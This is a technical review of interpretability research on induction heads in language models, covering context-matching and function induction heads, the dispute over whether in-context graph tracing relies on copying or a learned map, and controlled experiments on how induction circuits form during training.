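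The team tested three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and four models from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 families. All seven learned to predict the sequences. The researchers identified induction heads by prefix matching. On the new task, the induction heads in early layers attended to successors of the current token regardless of chunk, while some in later layers learned over the course of the sequence to attend to the successor from the right kind of chunk. When the team zeroed all the induction heads, the two smaller Qwen2.5 models fell to chance and the largest did much worse. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

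To find out where the later heads got their information, Saanum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell whether the current chunk was the same type as the previous one. They called a head a context-matching head if the classifier was right more than 85% of the time. Zeroing these heads sharply reduced the models' prediction accuracy and made induction heads attend to the right successors less often. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads that did not encode the context did much less damage.

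This control does not rule out that removing the context-matching heads also disrupts ordinary induction. Some of these heads attend to the previous token, and ordinary induction needs heads that do this. Without them, induction heads might be unable to find any successors, and the resulting drop in accuracy would not be evidence about context.

In a more precise experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, researchers removed one context-matching head (head 4 in layer 13), which attends to the immediately preceding token, and observed an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the one from the right context. Other heads must therefore have supplied the identity of the preceding token. The removed head was passing on information from further back, because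 the vector at the preceding position already contained information about earlier tokens.

Akyürek and colleagues described the same kind of chain in their small model, so the hidden context may be a longer match. In a chunk of eight tokens, the last two or three are often enough to identify the order. The classifier cannot rule this out, because it tests whether a chunk repeats the previous one, while the induction head needs information about which earlier chunks resemble the current one. The classifier also covers only one pair of heads in one model, although the comparison with random heads gave similar results in all seven models.

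The evidence from natural language is more limited. One text mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then ends "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". An induction head in a late layer attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in an early layer attended about equally to both. The late head's preference for the option that fit the context also appeared across 32 prompts, made from 16 texts with the two options in either order. Here the team measured attention but did not remove heads, so it is unclear how much the preference affects the model's answer.

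### Copying an operation

The induction heads described so far copy a token that already appears in the prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, chose a task whose answer need not appear there. In off-by-one addition, the examples show sums that are too large by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and the model should complete "3+3=" with 7. All six models they tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned the task to some extent and improved with more examples.

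The team traced the behaviour in Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, by path patching. They ran the model on the shifted sums and on the same sums with ordinary answers. They then replaced part of the first run with the corresponding part of the second, let the change reach only one chosen component, and checked whether the model moved back from 7 towards 6. The results led them to propose the following mechanism:

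1. At each "=" in the examples, the model computes the ordinary sum. After "1+1=" it expects 2.
2. The next token is 3. Previous-token heads at that position attend back to the "=" and register the mismatch between the expected answer and the actual one.
3. At the final "=", function induction heads attend to the answers in the examples and retrieve the operation that explains the mismatch, which is adding one.
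4. The model applies this operation to the ordinary sum of 3 and 3.

The function induction heads attend where an ordinary induction head would. Previous-token heads usually affect where an induction head attends, but Ye and colleagues traced their effect here through the values of the function induction heads, which determine what those heads write.

They tested the proposal by giving selected heads the outputs they had produced on ordinary addition. The table shows Gemma-2's accuracy with 16 examples of off-by-one addition in the prompt:

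| Heads replaced | Gives the shifted answer (%) | Gives the ordinary sum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 11 |
| Six function induction heads | 0 | 100 |
| Eight previous-token heads | 4 | 96 |
| Eight random heads | 89 | 9 |

Replacing six random heads also changed little. Zeroing the function induction heads or replacing their outputs with averages had the same effect as in the table. General damage cannot explain this result, because the model stopped performing the added step but began performing the ordinary one perfectly.

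To test what the heads write, the team moved their outputs into other prompts, such as "2=2, 3=", where a model should answer 3. Together, the outputs of nine heads (the original six and three weaker ones) shifted the model's preference to the next number up. No single head performed the whole operation. For a query $x$, one head raised the probability of $x+1$, another lowered that of $x$, and a third favoured all digits greater than $x$. A head that had copied an answer from the examples would have favoured the same number regardless of the query.

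The six heads are necessary for the behaviour, but the identified circuit does not fully produce it. Ye and colleagues measured the logit of the ordinary answer minus that of the shifted answer. The whole model scored 7.17 with ordinary examples and −1.26 with shifted ones. When they knocked out everything outside the circuit, the model scored 0.56 with shifted examples. The circuit therefore reproduces 78.4% of the change, but the ordinary answer still has a slightly higher logit. Gemma-2 was also more accurate when the right answer already appeared among the examples, so some of its success may come from ordinary copying.

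The same six heads matter in other tasks that add a shift to something the model can already do. One is a multiple-choice test in which the examples give the letter after the correct one. Another is a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet. Replacing the six heads cut accuracy to 12% on the multiple-choice test and 36% on the cipher. Replacing the three weaker heads as well cut it to about zero on both. But the mechanism seems to handle only simple shifts. In base-8 addition, the ordinary decimal sum needs correcting only when the units add up to eight or more. When both digits needed correcting, the model changed both in only 16 of 100 cases.

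Ye and colleagues found similar circuits in three other models. In Llama-2-7B, the function induction heads were in the last three layers. None was among the ten strongest FV heads in Todd and colleagues' ranking, which were all much earlier in the network. Both groups nevertheless carry information about the task to the final position. Ye and colleagues suspect that function induction heads are a kind of FV head that operates when a task has a second step. Todd and colleagues ranked their heads on one-step tasks, so a ranking based on off-by-one addition might have identified the later heads instead.

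### Labels, relations and symbols

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, apply the induction scheme to few-shot sentence classification. In their account, the model summarises each example sentence at the token, usually a colon, just before its label, then copies the summary into the label. At the end of the prompt, induction heads attend to labels whose summaries resemble the new sentence and copy those labels. The heads match whole sentences by meaning, so the words need not repeat.

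The team tested each step by blocking attention between the relevant tokens in all layers of Llama-3-8B. The intact model averaged 68.6% on six datasets with four examples and 50.7% without examples.

| Attention blocked | Loss of accuracy (points) | Loss from blocking random connections |
|---|---|---|
| From the label to the summary of its sentence | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| From the end of the prompt to the labels | 10.2 | 0.1 |
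| From the summary position to the example sentence | 30.6 | 1.6 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the circuit dominates few-shot classification while other routes run in parallel, but the figures support a more limited claim. Examples add 17.9 points in total, and blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the labels removes 57% of that gain. If the model mainly chose labels by matching sentences, blocking the copy of each sentence into its label should remove a similar share, because the labels would then have nothing to match on. But it removes only 3.4 points, or 19% of the gain. Much of what the labels contribute may therefore be simpler, such as showing which answers are possible.

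The paper also defines induction heads broadly, counting any head that attends strongly enough to the labels when processing the end of the prompt. More than half of these heads did not favour the correct label, so they meet the definition without making the comparison that is supposed to explain the model's answer.

Semantic induction heads depart further from the original circuit because their definition does not require the current token to match anything earlier in the text. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the name for heads that attend to one word and raise the probability of a related one. A head might attend to "pen" and promote "writing", because a pen is used for writing. The team examined the 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B on scientific abstracts annotated with relations such as "part of" and "used for".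 Between 5 and 15 heads stood out for each type of relation. Ren and colleagues infer that these heads play a crucial role in ICL because they emerged mainly around 4 billion tokens into training, when the model also began to pick up abstract rules from examples. This evidence rests on a coincidence in timing, and many things change that early in training.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call heads that work with abstract variables "symbolic induction heads". In an ABA pattern, for example, the first and third items are the same, and the letters stand for whatever words are in the prompt. The heads predict which variable comes next, and later heads look up the word it stands for. Symbolic induction heads may be the same as FV heads, since both convey what the task requires while other components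 supply the specific answer.

### One mechanism or several

The word "induction" was used loosely from the start. Olsson and colleagues conceded that the earlier Anthropic paper had been "a bit vague", applying the name to heads with several behaviours that tended to occur together. They then adopted a strict test using random tokens, but used it to argue that these heads do much more than literal copying. Later researchers have relied on either the strict test or the broad claim.

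The new mechanisms can be read as confirming that induction is a general scheme, in which earlier heads record something about what came before a position, and later heads find a matching record and copy what they find there. This fits n-gram and context-matching heads well. The formula from D'Angelo and colleagues covers matches of any length, and Saanum and colleagues showed that heads which pass the strict test also use context to choose among successors. To cover n-gram and context-matching heads, the 2022 account needs only a more flexible definition of a match.

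On the other reading, researchers have given one name to mechanisms that use different heads for different purposes. The separation between token and concept induction heads supports this, and semantic induction heads seem to share little with the original circuit beyond attending to an earlier word and promoting some output in response. Function induction is harder to classify because its heads attend where ordinary induction heads would but write an operation, and Ye and colleagues did not report whether these heads also copy random tokens.

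Removing heads could help distinguish the two readings. A team could identify the heads in one model that matter for copying random tokens, for off-by-one addition and for classifying sentences. It could then remove each group in turn, sparing any heads that belong to more than one group, and test the model on all three tasks. If the tasks share a mechanism, the groups should overlap heavily, or removing one should damage the other tasks too. If each group affects only its own task, the tasks depend on separate components, as random copying and translation largely do in Llama-2-7B.

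Separate heads could still carry out the same computation, so a second experiment would have to test the matching itself. Researchers could alter the information that one earlier position stores about the token before it, so that an answer in off-by-one addition appears to have followed a comma instead of "=". A head that finds answers by matching should then stop attending to that position, but attend to it again when the prompt ends in a comma. A head that attends to answers for another reason should be unaffected. If function induction heads and the heads that read labels both passed this test, it would be reasonable to call them induction heads even if none of them copied random tokens.

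## Whether ordinary induction explains in-context graph tracing

Function induction and sentence matching extend the idea of induction to tasks that literal copying cannot solve. By contrast, ordinary previous-token heads and induction heads may be enough to explain in-context graph tracing, although researchers first took the result as evidence of something richer.

In "ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations," Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) had language models read long random walks on a graph whose nodes were ordinary words. They concluded that a model rearranges its internal representations into something like a map of the graph, and that this lets it predict the next step. In two informal publications from 2026, researchers question whether the model needs the map.

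### A random walk on a grid of words

Take this invented grid, in which horizontal and vertical neighbours are connected:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | goat | brick |
| soup | chair | cloud |
| drum | leaf | coin |

A walk starts at one word and keeps moving to a random neighbour, producing a sequence such as "lamp goat chair leaf drum soup chair". The model receives only this sequence and must predict a word that could come next. After the last "chair", the valid words are "goat", "soup", "cloud" and "leaf". Accuracy is the total probability the model gives to valid words. If it gives 0.5 to "leaf", 0.2 to "goat" and 0.1 to "brick", its accuracy is 0.7.

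Park and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and a 4 × 4 grid of unrelated words. To see how the model represented each word, they averaged that word's residual-stream vectors after layer 26 of 32 over the last 50 tokens. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the averages varied most, and plotted the averages along them. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid, with neighbouring words close together. Rings and hexagonal grids also appeared in the plots.

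The team measured the match between the vectors and the graph by the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means neighbours have similar vectors. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, so Park and colleagues inferred that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to make valid predictions.

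### The case against copying

Park and colleagues considered whether the model might simply copy a word's neighbours from earlier in the walk. Their baseline assumed that a copier performs perfectly on any word that has appeared at least once. With $n$ words in the graph and $l$ tokens of context, the probability of this is

$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$$

For a grid of 25 words, the baseline reached 87% accuracy after 50 tokens. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then faster. A version of the baseline that required two earlier appearances did not fit Llama's curve either.

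This comparison rules out only a model that copies perfectly. Induction heads divide their attention among many positions, and their output competes with the predictions of the rest of the model, so copying might dominate the model's predictions only after many repetitions. On hexagonal grids, the model generally did worse than the baseline, so that result is not evidence of a more powerful mechanism than copying. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses a similar task and treats the point at which copying becomes possible as a reference, not as an upper bound on graph learning.

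Park and colleagues also tested whether the geometry affects predictions. They changed the first two principal components of the current word's vector to match those of another word, which moved it to a different place on the map. On the 4 × 4 grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random one. Changing three components raised the share from 57% to 68%.

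They described this experiment as preliminary and the causal role as incomplete. The result is also compatible with copying. The components that place a word on the map also help distinguish it from other words, so later heads might treat the altered vector as the other word and copy what had followed that word.

### Copying as the simpler explanation

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, pointed out that consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so if "leaf" has followed "chair" once, "leaf" is a valid prediction whenever "chair" appears again. A model that copies earlier successors will therefore make valid predictions without representing the grid that the words form. Once several successors of a word have appeared, the model can divide the probability among them.

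The reply is an informal blog post rather than a full research paper, and it appeared in the blog-post track of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* invites reviews and new interpretations of existing work, and ICLR's *A more open process* describes how reviewers assess anonymised posts.

Arditi reproduced the main results in Llama-3.1-8B on the 4 × 4 grid, where accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens. Arditi then ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how they attended on repeated random tokens and zeroed the highest-scoring ones:

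| Heads zeroed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |

Chance accuracy is about 0.19, because a word on this grid has on average three neighbours among the 16 words. Accuracy still rose with longer context after Arditi removed the induction heads, but it levelled off after Arditi removed the previous-token heads. This would make sense if weaker induction heads remained and still needed information from the previous-token heads.

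The abstract in the conference listing of Arditi's post describes task performance as "fully explained" by induction circuits, but the ablations do not establish this. With 32 induction heads ablated, accuracy was still about twice chance. The drop in accuracy from removing previous-token heads also does not favour copying as an explanation over an internal map of the graph, because any mechanism that learns the graph has to register which words occur next to each other. The induction-head ablations are more informative, although heads chosen by prefix matching can also have other functions.

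One way to distinguish plain copying from a map of the grid would be to use a walk that visits two neighbouring words, such as "goat" and "chair", many times but never moves between them. Copying alone would give the model no basis for predicting "chair" after "goat", whereas a model with a map could fill in the missing connection. Neither Arditi nor Ransome reports such a test. An ordinary 1,400-token walk on a 4 × 4 grid crosses each connection about 29 times in each direction on average, so either explanation could account for high accuracy at the end.

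### A grid without a map

Removing the top 32 previous-token heads disrupted the grid in Arditi's plots. Removing the top 32 induction heads left the grid visible, but accuracy fell to about 0.40. The grid geometry alone is therefore not enough for good predictions, although the induction heads might have been using it before they were removed.

Arditi explains the geometry by neighbour mixing. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the current word's vector, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for a word contains the word itself plus a mixture of its neighbours. As a simple model of this, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector $e_i$ and mixed them once:

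$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The plot showed no structure before mixing, but a clear grid after one round.

The 3 × 3 example shows why this works. Suppose the original vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random vectors with thousands of dimensions. The mixed vector for "lamp" is then "lamp" plus half of "goat" and half of "soup". The table gives its dot product with three other mixed vectors, which measures how much they share:

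| Word | Steps from "lamp" | Dot product with "lamp" after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| goat | 1 | 0.83 |
| chair | 2 | 0.25 |
| coin | 4 | 0 |

Nearby words share ingredients, so their vectors become similar even though nothing in the procedure represents rows, columns or the grid as a whole.

Neighbour mixing also predicts that a word's vector depends on the word before it. Arditi plotted the last 200 positions individually and found that when "math" followed "plane", its vector tended to lie between the average vectors for the two words. Other pairs showed the same pattern.

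The toy model leaves out much of what a transformer does. A real head transforms the previous word's vector before adding it, and it cannot copy the whole vector because its output has too few dimensions. Arditi acknowledges that previous-token heads are active from the start of the text, while the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. The averaging method cannot explain this delay in the original study, because Park and colleagues used a 50-token window at every walk length.

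Repeated mixing might explain how the geometry develops. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) proves that, in a theoretical model, representations converge to patterns that vary smoothly over the graph, with similar values for adjacent words. Arditi cites this work as a possible fuller account. It would not settle whether the model uses the geometry.

### Ransome's attempt to reconcile the accounts

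Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, repeated the experiment in the same model and recovered the grid with a different averaging method, which used the last four occurrences of each word. The plots also showed several new graph shapes, on which the model learned to predict neighbours. Ransome published the replication on a personal blog, without the review that Arditi's post received.

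One of its results supports neighbour mixing. Ransome compared the two-dimensional planes in which the grid appeared across ten runs. The planes were very similar when both the words and their positions were fixed, but barely aligned when the same words were in different positions. If a word's vector contains its neighbours, giving it new neighbours should change where the grid appears.

To test whether the geometry matters for prediction, Ransome combined the planes from ten runs into a three-dimensional subspace and removed it from the model's vectors while the model read ten new walks on the same grid. The post also reports removing what Ransome calls the top "copy heads". These appear to be the previous-token heads in Arditi's ablations, since the accuracy figures match.

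| Removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4 |
| Random three-dimensional subspace | 89.7 |
| Subspace containing the grid | 69.5 |
| Top 32 copy heads | 28 |
| Top 32 copy heads and the grid subspace | 20 |

Ransome concludes that the copy heads are mostly responsible for in-context graph tracing, but that the geometry is a significant part of how they do it. This view agrees with Arditi's about where the geometry comes from, but not that it is a mere by-product. The post wrongly says Arditi found that removing induction heads destroyed the geometry. Arditi found this only for removing previous-token heads.

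The drop from 89.4% to 69.5% is evidence that the model uses something in the subspace, but not necessarily the grid layout. A random subspace is a weak control because three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost no information about the words. The grid subspace contains the directions along which the 16 words differ most. To find a match, induction heads need to tell the words apart and use information about preceding words, and removing the grid subspace could make both harder. A better control would remove other directions that distinguish the words equally well but do not show the grid.

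Ransome also found that removing the top two copy heads and the subspace together did more damage than removing either alone, and concluded that each contributes something separate. But a single mechanism could produce the same pattern, because removing two heads leaves other previous-token heads working, and removing the subspace may then erase part of what they write.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a by-product. Induction heads must read the information that previous-token heads write. If this information also forms a grid when researchers average and plot it, removing it will harm predictions even if no part of the model uses distances or positions on the grid.

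### Walks on competing graphs

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues tried to distinguish copying from inferring graph structure in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) by interleaving walks on a grid and a ring. When the two graphs shared the same 16 words and contributed equally to the text, Llama-3.1-8B represented both graphs in separate subspaces. The team argues that copying local transitions would have produced a single blended representation.

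Kowalyshyn and colleagues also patched the model's final-position vector from a walk on one graph into a walk on the other that ended at the same word. By layer 30, this transferred 99% of the preference for the first graph's neighbours. The preference extended even to connections that had never occurred in the receiving prompt. They conclude that induction and a representation of the graph work together.

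The result for unseen connections is less decisive than it looks. The patched vector came from a 1,400-token walk in which those connections had probably occurred many times. By layer 30 of 32, the vector may already have contained words copied by induction heads. The team did not ablate individual heads but lists doing so as a next step.

### When copying the next word is not enough

Other studies used tasks in which the model cannot just continue the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found the same kind of geometry in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models predicted valid words reliably when they continued the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in a user's message and formatting tokens came before the answer. The geometry was about equally good in both cases. This fits the copying account,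 because an ordinary induction head matches the current token, which in the second case is a formatting token instead of the last word of the walk.

Lepori and colleagues then gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and asked them to apply it to a new word. No step in the walk directly supplies the answer. Accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid was about 40% at best. Six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the query uses another, so choosing at random among the remaining three would score 33%. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty.

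In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) showed three Qwen3 models up to 32 complete demonstrations of a similar two-step task before the final problem. Each demonstration had its own walk and a different arrangement of words. Accuracy improved on all five graph shapes, although the graph was no easier to decode from the models' vectors. Erasing the graph information did more damage, relative to erasing random directions, when the prompt contained demonstrations.

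Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that erasing random directions is again a limited control, because it does not show what would happen if they erased other information relevant to the task. Even so, plain copying explains the improvement on two-step moves less easily than it explains success at continuing a walk. Models may be able to use the map when a prompt shows them how, even if ordinary induction accounts for most of their accuracy on the original task.

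## How induction heads form in controlled training experiments

Experiments on fully trained models can show what induction heads do, but not why they appear so suddenly during training. To find out, researchers have trained small models on synthetic tasks, where they control the data and can interfere with parts of the circuit while it forms. Many of these tasks are hard to solve well without induction, so they can show how the circuit forms when a task requires it, but a language model might form it for other reasons.

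### Matching images to labels

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer, attention-only transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image that repeated one of the characters. The model had to give that character's label.

The standard setup had 50 characters and five labels, and each character's label changed at random from one sequence to the next. The model therefore couldn't rely on memorised labels and had to find the matching image in the prompt and copy the label after it.

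The loss first settled on a plateau at log 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a model that gives each of two labels a probability of one half. The model had learned to limit its predictions to the two labels in the prompt but not to pick the correct one, so its accuracy was 50%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among all five labels. Then the loss dropped sharply, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label. The model also generalised to 100 new characters and to pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training, so it had not simply memorised the training sequences.

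### Clamping parts of the circuit

A plateau followed by a sudden drop can arise when several parts are useful only in combination. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model made of three vectors. In a simpler version with three numbers, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - abc\right)^2$$

Gradient descent increases $a$ at a rate of $(1 - abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the rate depends heavily on whether the others are already in place:

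| Numbers fixed at 1 from the start | Initial rate at which $a$ grows |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| $c$ | 0.10 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0.90 |

When all three numbers can change, the loss hardly falls at first, because improving one has little effect while the other two are small. As they grow, each makes the others grow faster, and the loss falls quickly. If $b$ and $c$ are already at 1, the loss falls exponentially, with no plateau.

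Singh and colleagues developed a method they call clamping to look for parts of the induction circuit that depend on each other. Throughout training, they held chosen activations at the values a finished component would produce and let the rest of the model learn. If the loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, the rest of the model still contained parts that depended on each other. Ablating heads in saved checkpoints cannot provide this evidence because it doesn't change the course of training.

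They clamped a network that had only one active head in its second layer:

| Operation supplied from the start | How the rest of the circuit learned |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attending to the previous token | Similar to the unclamped network |
| Attending to the previous token and copying it | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
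| Previous-token operation and label copying | Closer to a smooth exponential curve |
| Everything except label copying | Smooth exponential curve |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the abrupt change comes mainly from three interacting subcircuits. The first copies information from each image to the label after it, the second matches the final image with that copied information, and the third copies the chosen label to the output. Earlier work focused on the first two and often treated the third as easy to learn, but supplying the third's copying operation removed much of the delay.

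The count of three subcircuits depends partly on how one reads the curves. When the matching subcircuit was learned alone, its curve was closer to exponential but not fully exponential, so it may still contain smaller interacting parts. In a separate test that varied the data, increasing the number of either characters or labels delayed the phase change. With the other subcircuits clamped, extra characters slowed matching but not copying, while extra labels slowed copying but not matching, as expected if they are separate subcircuits.

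Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models, just as extra labels did, because there are more possible tokens to copy. They did not test this on text.

### More heads than the task needs

All eight heads in the second layer of the full model developed some induction behaviour. Head 3 emerged first and became the strongest. The model scored about 98% with only head 3 left in the second layer, and about 98% with only the other seven. Yet removing just one of those seven had almost no effect, so removing heads one at a time can hide what they contribute.

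One induction head was enough to learn the task. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, every network reached near-perfect accuracy, but later than the full model did. Extra heads seem to form because they help reduce the loss sooner.

Head 3 emerged first in the full model and also learned fastest when trained alone, so the order may depend on how quickly each head can reduce the loss from its random starting point. Speed alone does not explain the rest of the order, because head 1 emerged second in the full model but was the third slowest when trained alone. Head 3 may have helped it learn. The first layer contained three previous-token heads, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads by itself, so heads in the two layers did not form fixed pairs.

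### Nineteen dimensions, three of which matter

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived mathematically how training builds the induction head circuit. Their task lists $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one item as a query. They simplified the transformer to two layers with one head each and no MLPs. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different pieces of information cannot interfere.

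If each item is a vector of length $D$, this model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 when $D$ is 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that training changes these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the value of $D$. Each way is a coordinated change to many weights, such as strengthening every connection that compares an item with a copy of itself. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- All weights start at zero.
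- Every update uses the average gradient over all possible sequences, not a random sample of them.
- Rotating the vectors for the items, the labels or the positions does not change how likely any sequence is.

The third assumption explains why so few dimensions remain. If no direction in the item vectors is special, the average gradient can only change how strongly whole types of information interact, and cannot favour one feature of an item over another. When the team trained the simplified model with ordinary random samples, its weights still had the predicted structure.

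Only three of the 19 parameters became large. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it, $\beta$ controls how strongly the query attends to the label that holds a matching item, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the model outputs the label it retrieves. Training these three alone produced an induction head slightly sooner than training all 19. The three parameters correspond closely to the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found by clamping. This agreement is useful because the two teams used different methods.

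The model learns the parameters in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. Before the attention layers have learned anything, they return an average of everything in the prompt. This average includes the right label, so outputting it is better than outputting nothing, and $\gamma$ grows first. Each label also contains a little information about its item, which is enough for $\beta$ to start growing. Once the model can match and output labels, sharper attention in the first layer helps a lot, and $\alpha$ grows soon after. In the image task, the model likewise learned which labels were in the prompt before it could choose between them.

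### Doubling the context

To calculate how long this takes, Muşat and colleagues also assumed that only the three parameters can change, that training proceeds continuously instead of in steps, that all item, label and position vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the query always repeats the last item. The model cannot take advantage of the last assumption, because the position vectors are random and do not indicate which pair came last.

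Under these assumptions, the time until $\gamma$ emerges grows in proportion to $N$, and the time until the whole induction head emerges grows in proportion to $N^2$:

$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_{\text{induction}} = \Theta(N^2)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ gives the rate of growth for large $N$ without fixing the constant. If the times are 1,000 and 10,000 units for 100 pairs (invented values), the law gives approximately:

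| Item-label pairs | Tokens in the context | Time until $\gamma$ emerges | Time until the induction head emerges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 401 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 400 | 801 | 4,000 | 160,000 |

The time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length $N$, so doubling the context makes it take four times as long. The growth is quadratic because the training signal is diluted twice. The right label is only one of $N$ in the average that the second layer returns, and the first layer's trace of each item also weakens in proportion to $N$. The team's simulations approached the predicted curve as $N$ grew.

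### Simpler strategies on the way to induction

A plateau can also occur because a model has found a simpler strategy that works fairly well. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on Markov chains with two or three symbols, where each symbol's probabilities depend only on the symbol before it. Every training sequence had its own randomly drawn probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the prompt.

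The best estimate comes from counting pairs. With $k$ possible symbols, the probability that $j$ comes after $i$ is close to

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, and $N_i$ is the number of times anything has followed $i$. Take the invented sequence A B A B A C A B A. Three strategies give very different predictions for the next symbol:

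| Strategy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all symbols as equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Count single symbols | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Count what followed A | 14% | 57% | 29% |

After an A, a prediction based on counts of single symbols favours another A because A is the most common symbol, even though A has never followed itself. An induction head that attends equally to every symbol that came after an A can supply the counts needed to predict from those symbols instead. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head.

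Their models went through the three strategies in the order shown in the table. The loss fell quickly to the level that counting single symbols achieves, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped again as the induction head formed. In one-layer models, the loss never dropped a second time. On chains where the next symbol depends on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through a fourth stage, in which they counted triples.

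Edelman and colleagues tested whether the intermediate strategy of counting single symbols helps or hinders learning induction by training models on chains where those counts give no useful information. These models learned induction much faster and without the long plateau, even when the team tested them on the original kind of chain. The altered chains may have been easier to learn from in other ways too, but the team's analysis of a simplified model also suggests that the intermediate strategy is a hindrance. Early in training, the gradient mainly pushes the first layer to attend to the current symbol, which is useful for counting single symbols, but induction requires attending to the previous one.

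An early partial solution can help or hinder the formation of an induction head. In the model that Muşat and colleagues analysed, learning to output the average label builds a necessary part of the circuit, whereas in the Markov chain experiments, learning to count single symbols moves the first layer away from the role it must eventually play.

### Longer dependencies and several circuits

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to n-gram Markov chains, where the next token depends on $n$ earlier tokens that need not be adjacent. It proved that training a transformer with two attention layers produces a generalised induction head. The first attention layer copies recent tokens to each position, an MLP selects those that help predict the next token, and the second attention layer attends to earlier positions whose selected tokens are similar to those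 at the current position. When $n$ is 1, this is an ordinary induction head.

In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the MLP first learns which earlier positions matter, then each first-layer head settles on one of those positions, and the second layer's attention sharpens last. Muşat and colleagues found that the first layer's attention emerged last, so neither order holds for induction in general. The two theories use different architectures, and Chen and colleagues simplified theirs by having first-layer heads attend by relative position alone and giving the MLP a special mathematical form.

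All these tasks reward matching and copying. In 2025, Minegishi and colleagues trained models on a task that copying cannot solve, and reported that training went through several phases with a different circuit in each. In-context learning therefore does not always emerge in a single jump, and forming an induction head may be only one of several changes when a task requires more than copying.

### Predicting the onset on natural text

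In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained language models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They also included six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They defined the onset of induction heads as the point where the highest prefix-matching score in the model begins to rise steeply.

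Two settings were enough to predict it: the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences the model processes before each update to its weights, and the context size $C$, which is the number of tokens per sequence. The number of updates before the onset is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Multiplying by $B$ and $C$ gives the number of training tokens. For four settings, the formula predicts:

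| Batch size | Context size | Updates before onset | Tokens before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,820 | 60 million |
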